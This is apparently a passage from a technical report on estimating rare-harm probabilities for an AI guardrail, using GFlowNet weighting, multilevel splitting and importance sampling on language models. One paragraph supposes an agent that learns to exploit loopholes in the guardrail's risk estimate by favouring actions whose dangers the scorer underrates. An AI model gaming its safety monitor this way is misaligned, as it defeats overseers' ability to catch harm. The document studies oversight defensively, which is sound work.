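The guardrail can avoid the sum over paths by weighting the path instead of the hypothesis. It needs a backward policy, which is a rule for taking a finished hypothesis apart one claim at a time. The rule gives every path a backward probability, P_B(τ|θ). If it removes each remaining claim with equal chance, a hypothesis with five claims has a backward probability of 1/120 for every order. The path weight is

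w(τ) = γ(θ) × P_B(τ|θ) / P_F(τ)

In the example this equals γ/q exactly, because the factors of 1/120 and 1/6 cancel.

The path weight also gives the right average when the network takes some orders more often than others. The network takes path τ with probability P_F(τ), which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves γ(θ) × P_B(τ|θ). The backward probabilities of all the paths to one hypothesis add up to 1, so summing over paths leaves γ(θ). The average of w × h is therefore Σγh and the average of w is Z, the two sums SNIS uses. This holds for any backward policy because, as *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) notes, the backward probabilities always add up correctly. The forward network must be able to take every path that the backward policy allows. Two networks can share path weights, as the two searches did earlier, because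 each can compute the probability of a path that the other took.

Using path weights adds variance. Among all the draws of one hypothesis, the path weight averages γ/q but changes with the order in which the network added the claims. Suppose the network builds each harmful hypothesis in one order 99% of the time, while the backward policy gives all 120 orders equal probability. The usual order gets a weight 119 times too small, and each of the other orders gets one 99 times too large. A run with 100 harmful draws has a 37% chance of containing only usual orders, and the numerator is then less than 1% of its correct value. So a search that covers every harmful hypothesis in the right proportions can still underestimate p severely. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the general inequality behind this, which is that the Kullback–Leibler divergence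 between two distributions over paths is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions over finished objects. In this case the mismatch in the orders multiplies exp(D), the rough number of draws needed, by about 92.

A backward policy that matches the order in which the network usually builds hypotheses removes most of this variance. If it always takes hypotheses apart along that order, the weights for that order are only 1% too large and the weights for all other orders are zero. Designers often train the backward policy together with the forward one, which brings the two closer together.

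Another remedy is to estimate q. For a finished hypothesis, the guardrail samples M orders from the backward policy and averages P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|θ) over them, which gives an unbiased estimate q̂. But the weight has q in its denominator, and 1/q̂ is on average higher than 1/q. To keep the weight unbiased, the guardrail should include the path the network actually took as one of the M orders and sample only the other M − 1. With 99 extra orders, the typical weight in the example rises from less than 1% of its correct value to roughly half.

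Kim and colleagues tested this kind of estimate, adjusted for symmetry, on 300 graphs small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. The estimates improved quickly as M grew. They were worse for graphs with 12 lines than for graphs with five, since many more paths lead to the larger ones, and better for a trained network than for an untrained one. Kim and colleagues say a single path would be enough for a fully trained network. Training aims to make P_F(τ) proportional to the reward times P_B(τ|θ) on every path, and once it has succeeded, the ratio P_F(τ)/P_B(τ|θ) is the same for every path to θ. The estimate of q is therefore most accurate when the network is well trained, which is also when the guardrail needs the estimate least.

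A language model that writes from left to right has only one path to each text, but many texts can state the same hypothesis. If the guardrail assigns the full γ of a hypothesis to every wording and divides by the probability of that wording alone, a hypothesis with 1,000 equally likely wordings gets a weight 1,000 times too large. The guardrail therefore needs to treat the wording as the path and include a backward probability, which is the probability of that wording given the meaning. The wordings of a sentence are harder to count than the orders of five claims.

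### Errors in the plausibility score

The other number in the weight is γ. If a neural network estimates it, each hypothesis gets γ multiplied by some error factor. For yes-or-no harm and a small p, SNIS then converges to

p × (average error factor of harmful hypotheses) / (average error factor of all hypotheses)

where both averages are over the posterior. If the errors have nothing to do with harm, the two averages are equal and cancel. Plain importance sampling with a Z from elsewhere lacks this protection. If the logarithm of the error factor follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average factor is 1.65 and so the estimate is 65% too high.

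Errors that cancel on average still add variance, and extra draws may not reduce it. A scoring network usually gives the same hypothesis the same score every time, so its errors average out across different hypotheses but not across repeated draws of the same one. With the bell-curve errors above, 100 equally important harmful hypotheses leave an error of about 13% in the numerator. If a single hypothesis accounts for nearly all the harm, as the database link does in the first hospital example, its whole error goes into the estimate.

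Errors related to harm do not cancel. Suppose the scorer learned from ordinary server records and gives unusual hypotheses a tenth of their proper score. If all the harmful hypotheses are unusual and nearly all the benign ones are ordinary, the estimate is about a tenth of p. In the three-group example, a scorer that made this error only on the billing-job hypotheses would lower the estimate from 0.01 to about 0.0019, even if the search covered both kinds of harm perfectly. The effective sample size would look normal. If the score is a product over 100 word fragments, underrating each fragment by 2.3% is enough to make the whole score about ten times too low.

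The score used in the weight matters more than the score used in the reward. If the training reward scores billing jobs too low, the network draws them less often and their weights rise to compensate, which increases the variance. But drawing more samples does not remove an error in the γ used to compute the weights. A designer with a fast, crude scorer and a slow, accurate one should therefore train the sampler with the first and compute the weights with the second.

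Correcting for such errors is one of the open problems on Bengio's list, and the agent itself could make them worse. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. An agent that did so would favour actions whose dangers the scorer underestimates, so the scorer's errors on those actions would be related to harm even if its errors were random to begin with.

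### Testing whether the sampler fits its target

Since weights can correct an imperfect sampler, a poor fit mostly adds variance. That variance can be enormous, so a developer would like to measure the fit before relying on the search. Some common measures are misleading. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, examined three: the number of high-reward objects found, the average reward of the best ones, and an "accuracy" score, which is the average reward of the samples divided by the average reward under the target, capped at 100%. They tested two GFlowNet variants that lacked a constraint needed for correct sampling. Both scored 100% for accuracy on every task, while a standard GFlowNet that sampled correctly scored between 81% and 97%. The faulty variants also found more high-reward objects.

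A search for harm can lead to the same mistake, as the three-group example showed. In *Signal from Structure* (2026), a variant that concentrated on objects with potentially high rewards found better top samples but matched the target distribution less closely.

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a test called flow consistency in subgraphs, or FCS. It takes a random batch of finished objects and computes the probability that the network produces each one, exactly if possible and otherwise with estimates from backward paths. It then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 within the batch, does the same with the rewards, and measures the total variation distance between the two, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. FCS is the average of this distance over many batches. Z cancels in the rescaling, so the test needs only γ or γh. On two tasks where the researchers could compute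 the true distance for the whole distribution, FCS had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with it and took up to 1,000 times less computation.

The test's guarantee is weaker. The true distance is at most the average FCS, plus a term for the limited number of batches, plus a term for the network's errors. This last term is the largest error in the total probability of any batch, multiplied by the number of possible hypotheses and divided by twice the batch size. With a million hypotheses and batches of 100, the multiplier is 5,000, so the guarantee is worthless unless the network gets the total probability of every possible batch right to within 0.0002.

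The choice of batches matters even more for a guardrail. Da Silva and colleagues drew theirs from the objects at the end of sampled building paths. If a developer drew them from the harm search in the three-group example, 90% of batches of 100 would contain no billing-job hypotheses. The harmful draws in those batches would show no mismatch, because the proportions among the database hypotheses are right, but the true distance from the harm-conditional posterior is about 0.9. Testing a sampler of the whole posterior would be no safer, because if harmful hypotheses make up a millionth of the posterior, a sampler that never produces one can be within a millionth of its target.

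The training loss measures how far the forward and backward flows disagree, and it takes less computation to use as a sign of fit. Hu and colleagues prove that a small loss guarantees an accurate sampler if training visits the paths where the flows disagree. Their bound for whole paths limits the divergence D between sampler and target to 0.28 when the loss is 0.01, a typical mismatch of about 14%, and training covers the disagreements evenly. If some disagreements are 1,000 times more important than their share of the training paths, the limit rises to 8.9, and exp(D) could be as high as about 7,700. If training never visits them, there is no limit. Nobody can compute the coverage in practice, because it depends on the paths where the network is wrong.

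Training can easily leave such gaps. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows a network that kept drawing samples from a region it had already learned well and misrepresented other high-probability regions. The proof by Hu and colleagues also applies only to networks that cannot return to an earlier state. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (2026) leaves open whether the two most common kinds of loss can certify accuracy when flow can circulate in loops, as it could in a network that both adds and deletes claims.

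Training can't remove some misfits, because the network can't distinguish between two partial hypotheses or two next steps. Da Silva and colleagues built cases in which one of two outcomes should have had 90% of the probability and the other 10%, but a common type of network for graphs had to give both 50%. Da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026), in *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, found that a very simple sampler moving along a line of positions missed the most probable ones entirely, and that letting each step depend on the whole path so far gave a near-perfect fit. Weights can easily correct a 50–50 split, but in practice they don't help with a region that the sampler almost never reaches.

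All these tests used small or specialised problems. Da Silva and colleagues did not try FCS on language or molecule design, and UK AISI lists efficient testing of GFlowNets as an unsolved problem. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) reports that the networks generalise less well as the number of possible objects grows, and a guardrail would have to handle more objects than these tests did.

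The most useful test for a guardrail may be to check individual hypotheses. A trained GFlowNet implies a reward for every hypothesis, equal to the network's learned total flow times q(θ). A developer can estimate this reward from backward paths without waiting for the network to draw the hypothesis. Comparing the estimate with the intended reward for a planted hypothesis would show whether the network underweights that kind of harm. The comparison is noisiest where the network has trained least, so checking the hypotheses that matter most may take many backward paths. It also has to count symmetries correctly. Kim and colleagues warn that if a developer ignores symmetries both in training and in estimating q, the estimates can still track the rewards while the network's samples are skewed.

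## Multilevel splitting: reaching rare harm in stages

Importance weighting needs q, the probability that the search draws a given hypothesis, which can be the hardest number to get when a neural network runs the search. Multilevel splitting doesn't need q. The guardrail starts from ordinary posterior draws and moves towards harm in stages, each common enough to measure with a modest sample. The method is about as old as importance sampling. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces it to simulations of particle transmission and polymer molecules in the 1950s.

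### The algorithm on hypotheses

Splitting needs a progress score, s(θ), which ranks hypotheses by how close they come to harm. The harm score h can serve if it rises gradually, but in the hospital example h is 0 or 1, so the designer has to build a finer score. A hypothesis could score 1 if the directory is a link, 2 if the link also leads to the live patient database, and 3 if there is also no backup, in which case the deletion destroys the records. Suppose each step has a probability of one in 100 given the step before, so that p is one in a million.

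The guardrail draws 1,000 hypotheses from the posterior. About ten of them score 1 or more, so it drops the other 990 and records a surviving share of 0.01. It copies the survivors at random until it has 1,000 hypotheses again, then edits each copy, so that the population becomes varied while every member keeps a score of at least 1. About ten of the edited hypotheses score 2 or more. The guardrail records another 0.01, then copies and edits again. In the last population about ten hypotheses score 3, and the estimate is the product of the three shares:

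p = P(s ≥ 1) × P(s ≥ 2 | s ≥ 1) × P(s ≥ 3 | s ≥ 2)

The edits must preserve the posterior above the current level. If the population follows the posterior restricted to hypotheses that score 1 or more, it must still do so after the edits. A Metropolis step achieves this. The guardrail proposes a random change from θ to θ′ and rejects it if θ′ falls below the level. Otherwise it accepts the change with probability

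min(1, γ(θ′) g(θ|θ′) / [γ(θ) g(θ′|θ)])

where g(θ′|θ) is the probability that the editor proposes θ′ when it starts from θ. After a rejection the old hypothesis stays in the population. Z would appear above and below the line, so it cancels, and q never comes in. If the editor picks a claim at random and reverses it, the two edit probabilities are equal and cancel too. If a language model rewrites the hypothesis, the guardrail needs the probability of the rewrite in both directions, and the trouble with many wordings for one meaning comes back on a smaller scale.

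The product is the probability that a hypothesis reaches the top of the ladder, which equals p only when harm is yes-or-no. For graded harm scores, the guardrail also counts the hypotheses it drops. Each one dropped at the first cut adds its h times 1/1,000, each one dropped at the second cut adds its h times 0.01/1,000, and so on. The sum, including the hypotheses that reach the top, estimates p. The dropped hypotheses can matter a good deal. If a tenth of the posterior has an h of 0.00001, those hypotheses add one in a million to p, as much as a certain disaster with a one-in-a-million posterior probability, even if none of them comes near the top.

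### The error when the moves are perfect

Suppose that the edits are so thorough that each population is a fresh, independent sample from the posterior above its level. With n hypotheses and a chance p_k of passing stage k, the relative variance of the estimate is then roughly the sum over the stages of

(1 − p_k) / (n p_k)

For the three-step ladder and 1,000 hypotheses, this sum is about 0.3, which gives an error of about 55%. A finer score would allow six levels with a chance of one in ten each. The sum would then be 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, and the error about 23%. Cérou and Guyader note that the best arrangement makes the chances as even as possible. With one level at one in 100 and four at one in ten, the error would be 37%.

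Nobody knows in advance which levels would be equally hard to pass, so the guardrail sets each level from the current population, for example at the score that only the top tenth exceed. Cérou and Guyader proved that for large populations this adaptive version is as precise as one with the best fixed levels. Their proof assumes that the score has a smooth distribution, which a count of claims does not have.

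The most gradual version replaces one hypothesis at a time. The guardrail drops the lowest scorer, adds an edited copy of a random survivor and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n. In the ideal case, the number of replacements, J, follows a Poisson distribution with mean n log(1/p), which is about 13,800 for p = 0.000001 and n = 1,000. The average of (1 − 1/n)^J is then exp(−log(1/p)) = p. The relative variance is p^(−1/n) − 1, or about 0.014, so the relative standard error is about 12%. The table compares several rules for the same p and n.

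| Rule | Stages | Hypotheses generated | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a tenth | 6 | 5,500 | 23% |
| Keep half | 20 | 10,500 | 14% |
| Keep three quarters | 48 | 12,800 | 13% |
| Replace one at a time | 13,800 | 14,800 | 12% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1 | 14,800 | 820% |

The last three splitting rules are about equally efficient after accounting for computation. Dropping half the population at once is probably better for a guardrail that has to answer quickly, because it can edit the 500 copies in parallel. Each copy also needs several edits. With 20 edits per copy, the one-at-a-time rule evaluates γ about 280,000 times, while ordinary sampling would need about 72 million draws for the same error. The advantage over ordinary sampling grows as harm gets rarer. At a probability of one in a billion, 1,000 hypotheses still give an error of about 14%.

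Even in this ideal case, a small population usually makes the estimate too low. With ten hypotheses instead of 1,000, a typical run makes about 138 replacements and gives an estimate of 0.9 to the power 138, roughly half the true value of one in a million. The average over many runs is still right because a few runs give estimates several times too high.

### When the estimate is unbiased

Several proofs of unbiasedness cover different versions of the algorithm. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) credits the result for the one-at-a-time rule to Guyader and colleagues. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) extended it to any number of replacements per stage. Both results assume that the algorithm can draw exactly from the distribution above each level, a condition that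 the 2015 paper calls rarely satisfied in real applications.

However slowly the edits mix, the estimate is exactly unbiased if the designer fixes the levels beforehand and the edits preserve the posterior above each level. Subedi and colleagues rely on the same property for their steered climate simulations. When the levels come from the population itself, Cérou and Guyader's result guarantees only that the estimate converges to p as the population grows. If a guardrail needs an exactly unbiased estimate, its designer can use a pilot run to choose the levels, then start again with a new population and those levels held fixed.

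*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves the most general theorem, which covers simulated paths of a process that moves step by step at random. The rare event is that a path reaches one region before another. A copy follows its parent's path up to the first moment above the current level, then continues with new random numbers, so no Metropolis edits are necessary. The estimate is unbiased for any progress score, any population size and any minimum number of replacements, even with adaptive levels. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues say they have this dynamic setting in mind, not the static one, in which each member of the population is a finished object. Hypotheses that the guardrail edits as wholes belong to the static setting.

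However, a network that builds a hypothesis claim by claim does produce a path. A guardrail could score the partial hypotheses, drop those that have made the least progress, and let the network finish copies of the others from the point where they passed the level. The theorem would then apply to the network's own distribution, not the posterior. To correct for the difference, the guardrail would average path weight times harm score over all the paths, including the dropped ones. That average is Σγh, and the weights would again be unstable if the network fit the posterior badly.

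*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to text. The algorithm pauses generation at set points and groups the partial responses into bins. It copies responses in bins with few and removes some from crowded ones, keeping each bin's total weight the same. The estimate is unbiased however the bins are formed, but its variance rises when one bin mixes partial responses with very different chances of ending in the rare event.

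### Why most runs can still be too low

Suppose that, for the hospital ladder, billing-job accidents are nine times as probable as the database accident, as in the three-group example. The database accident has a probability of one in a million and the billing accidents nine in a million, so p is one in 100,000. A complete accident of either kind scores 3. But the designer considered only links when building the ladder, so a hypothesis that contains most of a billing accident (a nightly job reads the directory and writes to the dosage records) scores 0.

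The first cut removes all these half-built billing hypotheses. In 99.1% of runs, none of the original 1,000 draws contains a complete billing accident, so the run continues with links only and its estimate is about one in a million, a tenth of p. In the other 0.9%, a complete billing accident is present from the start with a weight of 1/1,000. It survives every cut, its copies fill the later populations, and the estimate is about 0.001, a hundred times p. The estimates still average to p over all runs.

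Edits that sampled the posterior thoroughly would find the billing accidents and correct the estimate, since these accidents make up 0.09% of the posterior above the first level and about 8% above the second. Real edits would have to turn a link hypothesis into a billing accident one claim at a time, keeping the link claim until the accident was complete. If the evidence makes any of the hypotheses in between very improbable, the population will almost never reach a billing accident.

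Someone who repeated the run ten times would have a 91% chance of seeing ten estimates near one in a million, with a standard error of about 17%. Glasserman and colleagues called this "apparent bias" because the estimator is unbiased but looks biased over any practical number of runs. Bréhier and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation of a particle that moves at random in a landscape with two valleys, connected by an upper and a lower channel. They estimated the probability that the particle reaches the far valley before it falls back into the near one. They did six million runs for each of several progress scores, and each run used 100 paths and replaced the lowest-scoring one at each stage. At the lowest temperature they report in detail, the true probability was about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and about three quarters of it came from paths through the upper channel.

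| Progress score | Distance from the start | Horizontal position |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that gave zero | 38% | 8% |
| Non-zero runs that used only the upper channel | 51% | 0.04% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Non-zero runs that used only the lower channel | 48% | 99% |
| Average estimate in those runs | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Average over all runs | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

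The two averages agree, as the theorem requires. But with horizontal position as the score, nearly every run that gave an answer found only the lower channel and estimated less than a third of the true probability. About four runs in 10,000 found the upper channel and overestimated the probability by a factor of about 2,000. The 1,000 largest estimates from the six million runs made up about four fifths of the average, compared with about a quarter when the score was distance from the start. Horizontal position undervalues a path towards the upper channel, probably because the path has to climb before it gets far to the right.

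With too few runs, the confidence intervals for the different scores did not overlap, because a sample without the rare runs that give high estimates greatly understates the variance. At a lower temperature, even six million runs were not enough to make them overlap. The usual intervals are sound in the ideal setting, since Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015) proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the estimates approach a normal distribution as the population grows. The theorem does not guarantee sound intervals when paths can take several routes and the score favours the wrong one.

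Bréhier and colleagues also tried their four progress scores on a second landscape, where changing one parameter split the single route between the valleys in two but left the probability about the same. With one route, all four scores gave similar errors, even at very small probabilities. With two routes, horizontal position gave a much larger error than the other scores.

### Moves that do not mix and runs that end at zero

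If the editor never gets an edit accepted, every later population consists of copies of the original draws. Splitting is then no better than ordinary sampling, and at p = 0.000001 it gives an estimate of zero in at least 99.9% of runs. Real editors fall somewhere between this and the perfect case. They tend to have fewer edits accepted as the level rises, because the region above it shrinks and more edits fall outside. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a language model's internal activations and uses gradients to propose edits that the algorithm is more likely to accept.

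Counting ancestors gives some idea of how much the edits need to change the copies. With 1,000 hypotheses and six cuts that each keep a tenth, the hypotheses that pass the last cut descend from only about 27 of the original draws, even when everything goes well. In one of Bréhier and colleagues' small runs, all 20 final paths came from two ancestors. Unless the edits have since changed every copy beyond recognition, the estimate depends on a handful of hypotheses. Counting ancestors cannot reveal a group that has no descendants, so it would not show that the billing accidents were missing.

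A run can also die out if no hypothesis scores above the current level, because the guardrail then has nothing to copy and the estimate is zero. With the three-step ladder and 100 hypotheses, this happens at the first cut in 37% of runs. But how often a score produces zeros is a poor guide to its quality. In the two-channel landscape, distance from the start gave zero far more often than horizontal position did, yet it was a much better score. Bréhier and colleagues trace the zeros from distance to a hollow in the upper channel just below the final level, where paths got stuck before falling back.

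Relying on a single run is dangerous even with a good score, because a guardrail allows the action when the estimate is zero. If 38% of runs give zero, five independent runs will all give zero less than 1% of the time. Bréhier and colleagues recommend many small runs over a few large ones because separate runs are easy to do in parallel. That advice suits paths, for which their unbiasedness theorem holds at any population size. For hypotheses with adaptive levels, unbiasedness holds only as a large-population result, so a designer who follows the advice should fix the levels first.

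### Choosing the ladder

If harm is scored only as yes or no, splitting has a single level and is the same as ordinary sampling. The designer therefore has to supply a score that rises gradually, as in annealing. This score could count the conditions for an accident that are met, or a language model could rate how close a hypothesis comes to predicting the loss of the records. The score doesn't have to be accurate, because it affects only the variance of the estimate, provided that every harmful hypothesis ends up above the last level or the guardrail keeps the dropped hypotheses in its average.

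Bréhier and colleagues give a useful test of a score when there are several routes to the harm. Among paths that reach a level, the relative likelihood of the routes should not change much from one level to the next. The hospital ladder fails this test badly, because billing accounts for 90% of the harm but almost none of the hypotheses above the first level involve billing. A ladder that also gave a point for each piece of a billing accident would keep hypotheses with only some of those pieces in the population.

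The best score for a path is the probability that it will reach the event from its present position, which makes different routes comparable. For a partly built hypothesis, the score would be the probability that the network completes it as a harmful one. Nobody knows this probability at the outset, but a designer could estimate it from one set of runs and use the estimate as the score for the next. Bréhier and colleagues mention such updating as a direction for future work.

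The rules for copying are also flexible, because the theorem for paths allows extra copies along a neglected route as long as the weights account for them. A guardrail could similarly reserve places in each population for hypotheses about billing, or about any other type of accident on a list. As with a list of prompts for a broad search, this protects only the types someone has thought of.

The estimate has the same average whichever score is used, so estimates from different scores can be checked against each other. Bréhier and colleagues advise using several scores and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. As with two searches that use different proposals, a gap between the estimates shows that something is missing, but agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is.

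Hypotheses scored 0, 1, 2 or 3 often tie, so the guardrail must drop every hypothesis at or below the cut and multiply its estimate by the share that survives. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that always dropped only one path, even when several tied for last. Where the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, it gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², because the ties led to extra rounds and each round multiplied the estimate by another factor below 1. Unlike apparent bias, this error does not go away with more runs. Cérou and Guyader break ties by giving each member of the population a random number and using it to order equal scores.

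### Splitting compared with importance weighting

Both methods fail most seriously when they miss a kind of harm. Splitting can miss it if the ladder discards its early forms and the edits cannot recreate them, and a search can miss it by rarely drawing it.

Multilevel splitting accepts or rejects edited hypotheses according to the plausibility score γ, so errors in γ make its estimate converge to the same wrong value as self-normalised importance sampling (SNIS).

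Other failures affect only one method. SNIS can estimate the probability of harm as 1 when its search draws too few harmless hypotheses. Splitting avoids this because its first population comes from the posterior and consists almost entirely of harmless hypotheses. It also avoids weights that multiply many small mismatches, since all the hypotheses in a population count equally. But it needs edits that mix, and its first population must come from a sampler that follows the posterior. If that sampler produces links twice as often as it should, the first surviving share doubles, and so does the estimate.

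Weighting takes less computation than splitting when a good search exists. At p = 0.000001, SNIS with the best proposal has an error of about 6% after 1,000 draws, while one-at-a-time splitting has twice that error after generating 14,800 hypotheses. Splitting also makes less use of what a language model has learned about accidents, which can enter only through the ladder and the edits. A guardrail that checks fifty actions against the same evidence can reuse the first population for all of them, but it has to run the later stages separately for each action because each has its own harm score.

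Some algorithms combine splitting with importance sampling. Subedi and colleagues give each simulated path a weight and copy the heavy ones only when the effective sample size falls below a set share of the population, which discards unpromising paths before the weights become too uneven. Helal and Elvira keep the ladder of levels but replace the edits with importance sampling. At each level they draw from several proposals with shared weights, then move the proposals towards the draws that got furthest. They designed this partly in response to an earlier method that re-centred a single proposal on the best sample so far, and so could settle on one way for a system to fail and neglect the others. Using several proposals makes that less likely, although the designer still chooses where each one starts.

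## Measured accuracy on language models

The closest tests of these methods estimate how often a language model produces a rare output, such as a harmful answer to a question it almost always refuses. The texts the model could write take the place of hypotheses about the world, the model's probability of writing each text replaces the posterior, and a yes-or-no check on the text replaces the harm score. Researchers usually sample from a copy of the model modified to produce the rare output more often. They weight each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

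Heavy-tailed weights and missed kinds of harm also occur with language models. The weights are heavy-tailed because the weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token. The samples can miss a kind of harm because a copy of the model can produce one kind of harmful answer often and another almost never.

These tests use exact importance weights. A language model gives an exact probability for every text, and so does the copy. The language model's probabilities add up to 1, so Z is 1 and plain importance sampling is available. A guardrail would have a γ from an imperfect scorer, an unknown Z and many wordings for each hypothesis, so these tests measure accuracy under better conditions than a guardrail would face.

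### Finding a true value to compare with

Testing an estimate requires the true probability, which takes a lot of computation to find when the event is rare. Wu and Hilton set an early standard in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They fed random strings of tokens to small transformers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. For each of eight kinds of input, they computed reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in that many inputs. Parulekar and Liu, who reused the benchmark, put the standard error of such a reference value at about 48%.

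Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved from random strings to chat models. They put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models: two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. A separate model graded the answers, and those graded at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful. When each model gave its single most likely answer, between 0.3% and 16.6% of the questions got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 random answers per question, between 17.9% and 99.5% of the questions got at least one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74%.

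Those 10,000 answers also served as the reference, and they are a weak reference for rare harm. A question with a true probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answer. Angell and colleagues left out every question whose reference value was zero, and for plotting they raised all estimates below 0.000001 to that figure. Leaving out those questions distorts the comparison at low probabilities. A question with a true probability of one in 100,000 has only a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer and staying in the comparison. If it stays in, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate would look like a severe underestimate.

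The smallest estimates have not been checked. For Phi-4 and a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the weighted estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, it would take about 600 billion ordinary samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one such answer. The estimate could be right, or it could be too low because the copy of the model used for sampling gives harmful answers in words the original would hardly ever use and misses the words it would use. For the same question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, but a reworded version of the question gave 0.14.

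Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate another way. Their main event is that a particular word fragment, v, appears somewhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. At each step of writing, the model assigns v a probability of coming next, whether or not it then chooses v. The probability of the event is the average, over ordinary texts, of

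Σ P(v comes next | text so far), over the steps before v first appears

Every ordinary text adds a small positive amount to this average, so v doesn't have to appear in any of them. With 1,024,000 texts, the standard error was 0.74% for a fragment with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.3% for one with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. Counting how often either fragment appeared in this many texts would have given zero more than 99% of the time.

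Yang and colleagues used this shortcut only to compute the reference values. The methods under test had access only to whether the event had happened in each sampled text. The study covers 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. It includes fragments with probabilities down to about one in a billion, some events that require several words, and some that require a text to pass a profanity threshold. The shortcut helps less with multi-word events and cannot be used for profanity events, so the rarest reference values for these events have standard errors between 4% and 18%.

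### How many draws weighting saves

Angell and colleagues used a single modified copy of each model for all the questions and chose its settings using a tenth of them. They could also blend the copy with the original model, which works like the defensive mixture described earlier. They then compared estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per question with reference estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. The two agreed closely for most of the questions in the comparison, and overall the weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy. About 500 weighted answers were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary answers would include no harmful ones in 95% of runs.

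The same approach worked on questions that were not harmful. On two of the models, Angell and colleagues estimated how often an answer flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 questions for each fault. Weighting was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, the rarer fault.

Another model also wrote 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 original questions, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary sampling confirmed the highest estimates. On a subset of 100 questions, sampling 100 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original questions and 61% of the worst rewordings. This test shows that high estimates are usually justified, but it provides little evidence about whether low ones are.

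Estimates for single questions can also be combined to forecast harm across a set of new questions. If a fraction F of questions have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new questions exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.99 and n = 100, this chance is 63%. Angell and colleagues measured F on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and found that the forecasts were accurate for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both parts, and new questions would be harder to forecast.

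The reduction in computing time is much larger in the study by Yang and colleagues because their events are much rarer. They counted how many draws a method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For an event with probability p, ordinary sampling meets this standard at about 3/p draws, when the event has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small. The last column is the computing time of ordinary sampling divided by that of weighting, which includes the time to train the copy.

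| Event | Probability | Ordinary draws | Weighted draws | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three common words in order, 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |
| Three words in order, one of them rare, 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| The same three words in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| One fragment, 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750× |
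| One fragment, 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |

Weighting needed fewer draws than ordinary sampling in 230 of the 235 single-fragment cases. For fragments of similar rarity in 10 tokens, the larger model needed 1,445 draws and the smaller one 349. For the common event in the first row, the training made weighting take about 59 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

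Yang and colleagues trained a new copy for every event, which took about three and a half minutes per event for GPT-2 Small with 10 tokens and 45 minutes for Gemma-2, on one high-end graphics processor. A guardrail that had to do the same for each proposed action would delay the agent for a long time. Using one copy for many questions, as Angell and colleagues did, spreads the training time across them but makes the copy more likely to suit some questions badly.

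The training signal was also informative here, because raising the probability the copy gives to a fragment at each step makes that fragment more common. Yang and colleagues chose such signals to isolate the problem of learning a good proposal. For an accident with many possible causes, nobody has such a direct signal for the whole event.

### Texts that the copy misses

Yang and colleagues use the term under-coverage for event texts to which the copy gives too little probability. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which together give

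relative variance = (1/n) × [(1 + χ²)/s − 1]

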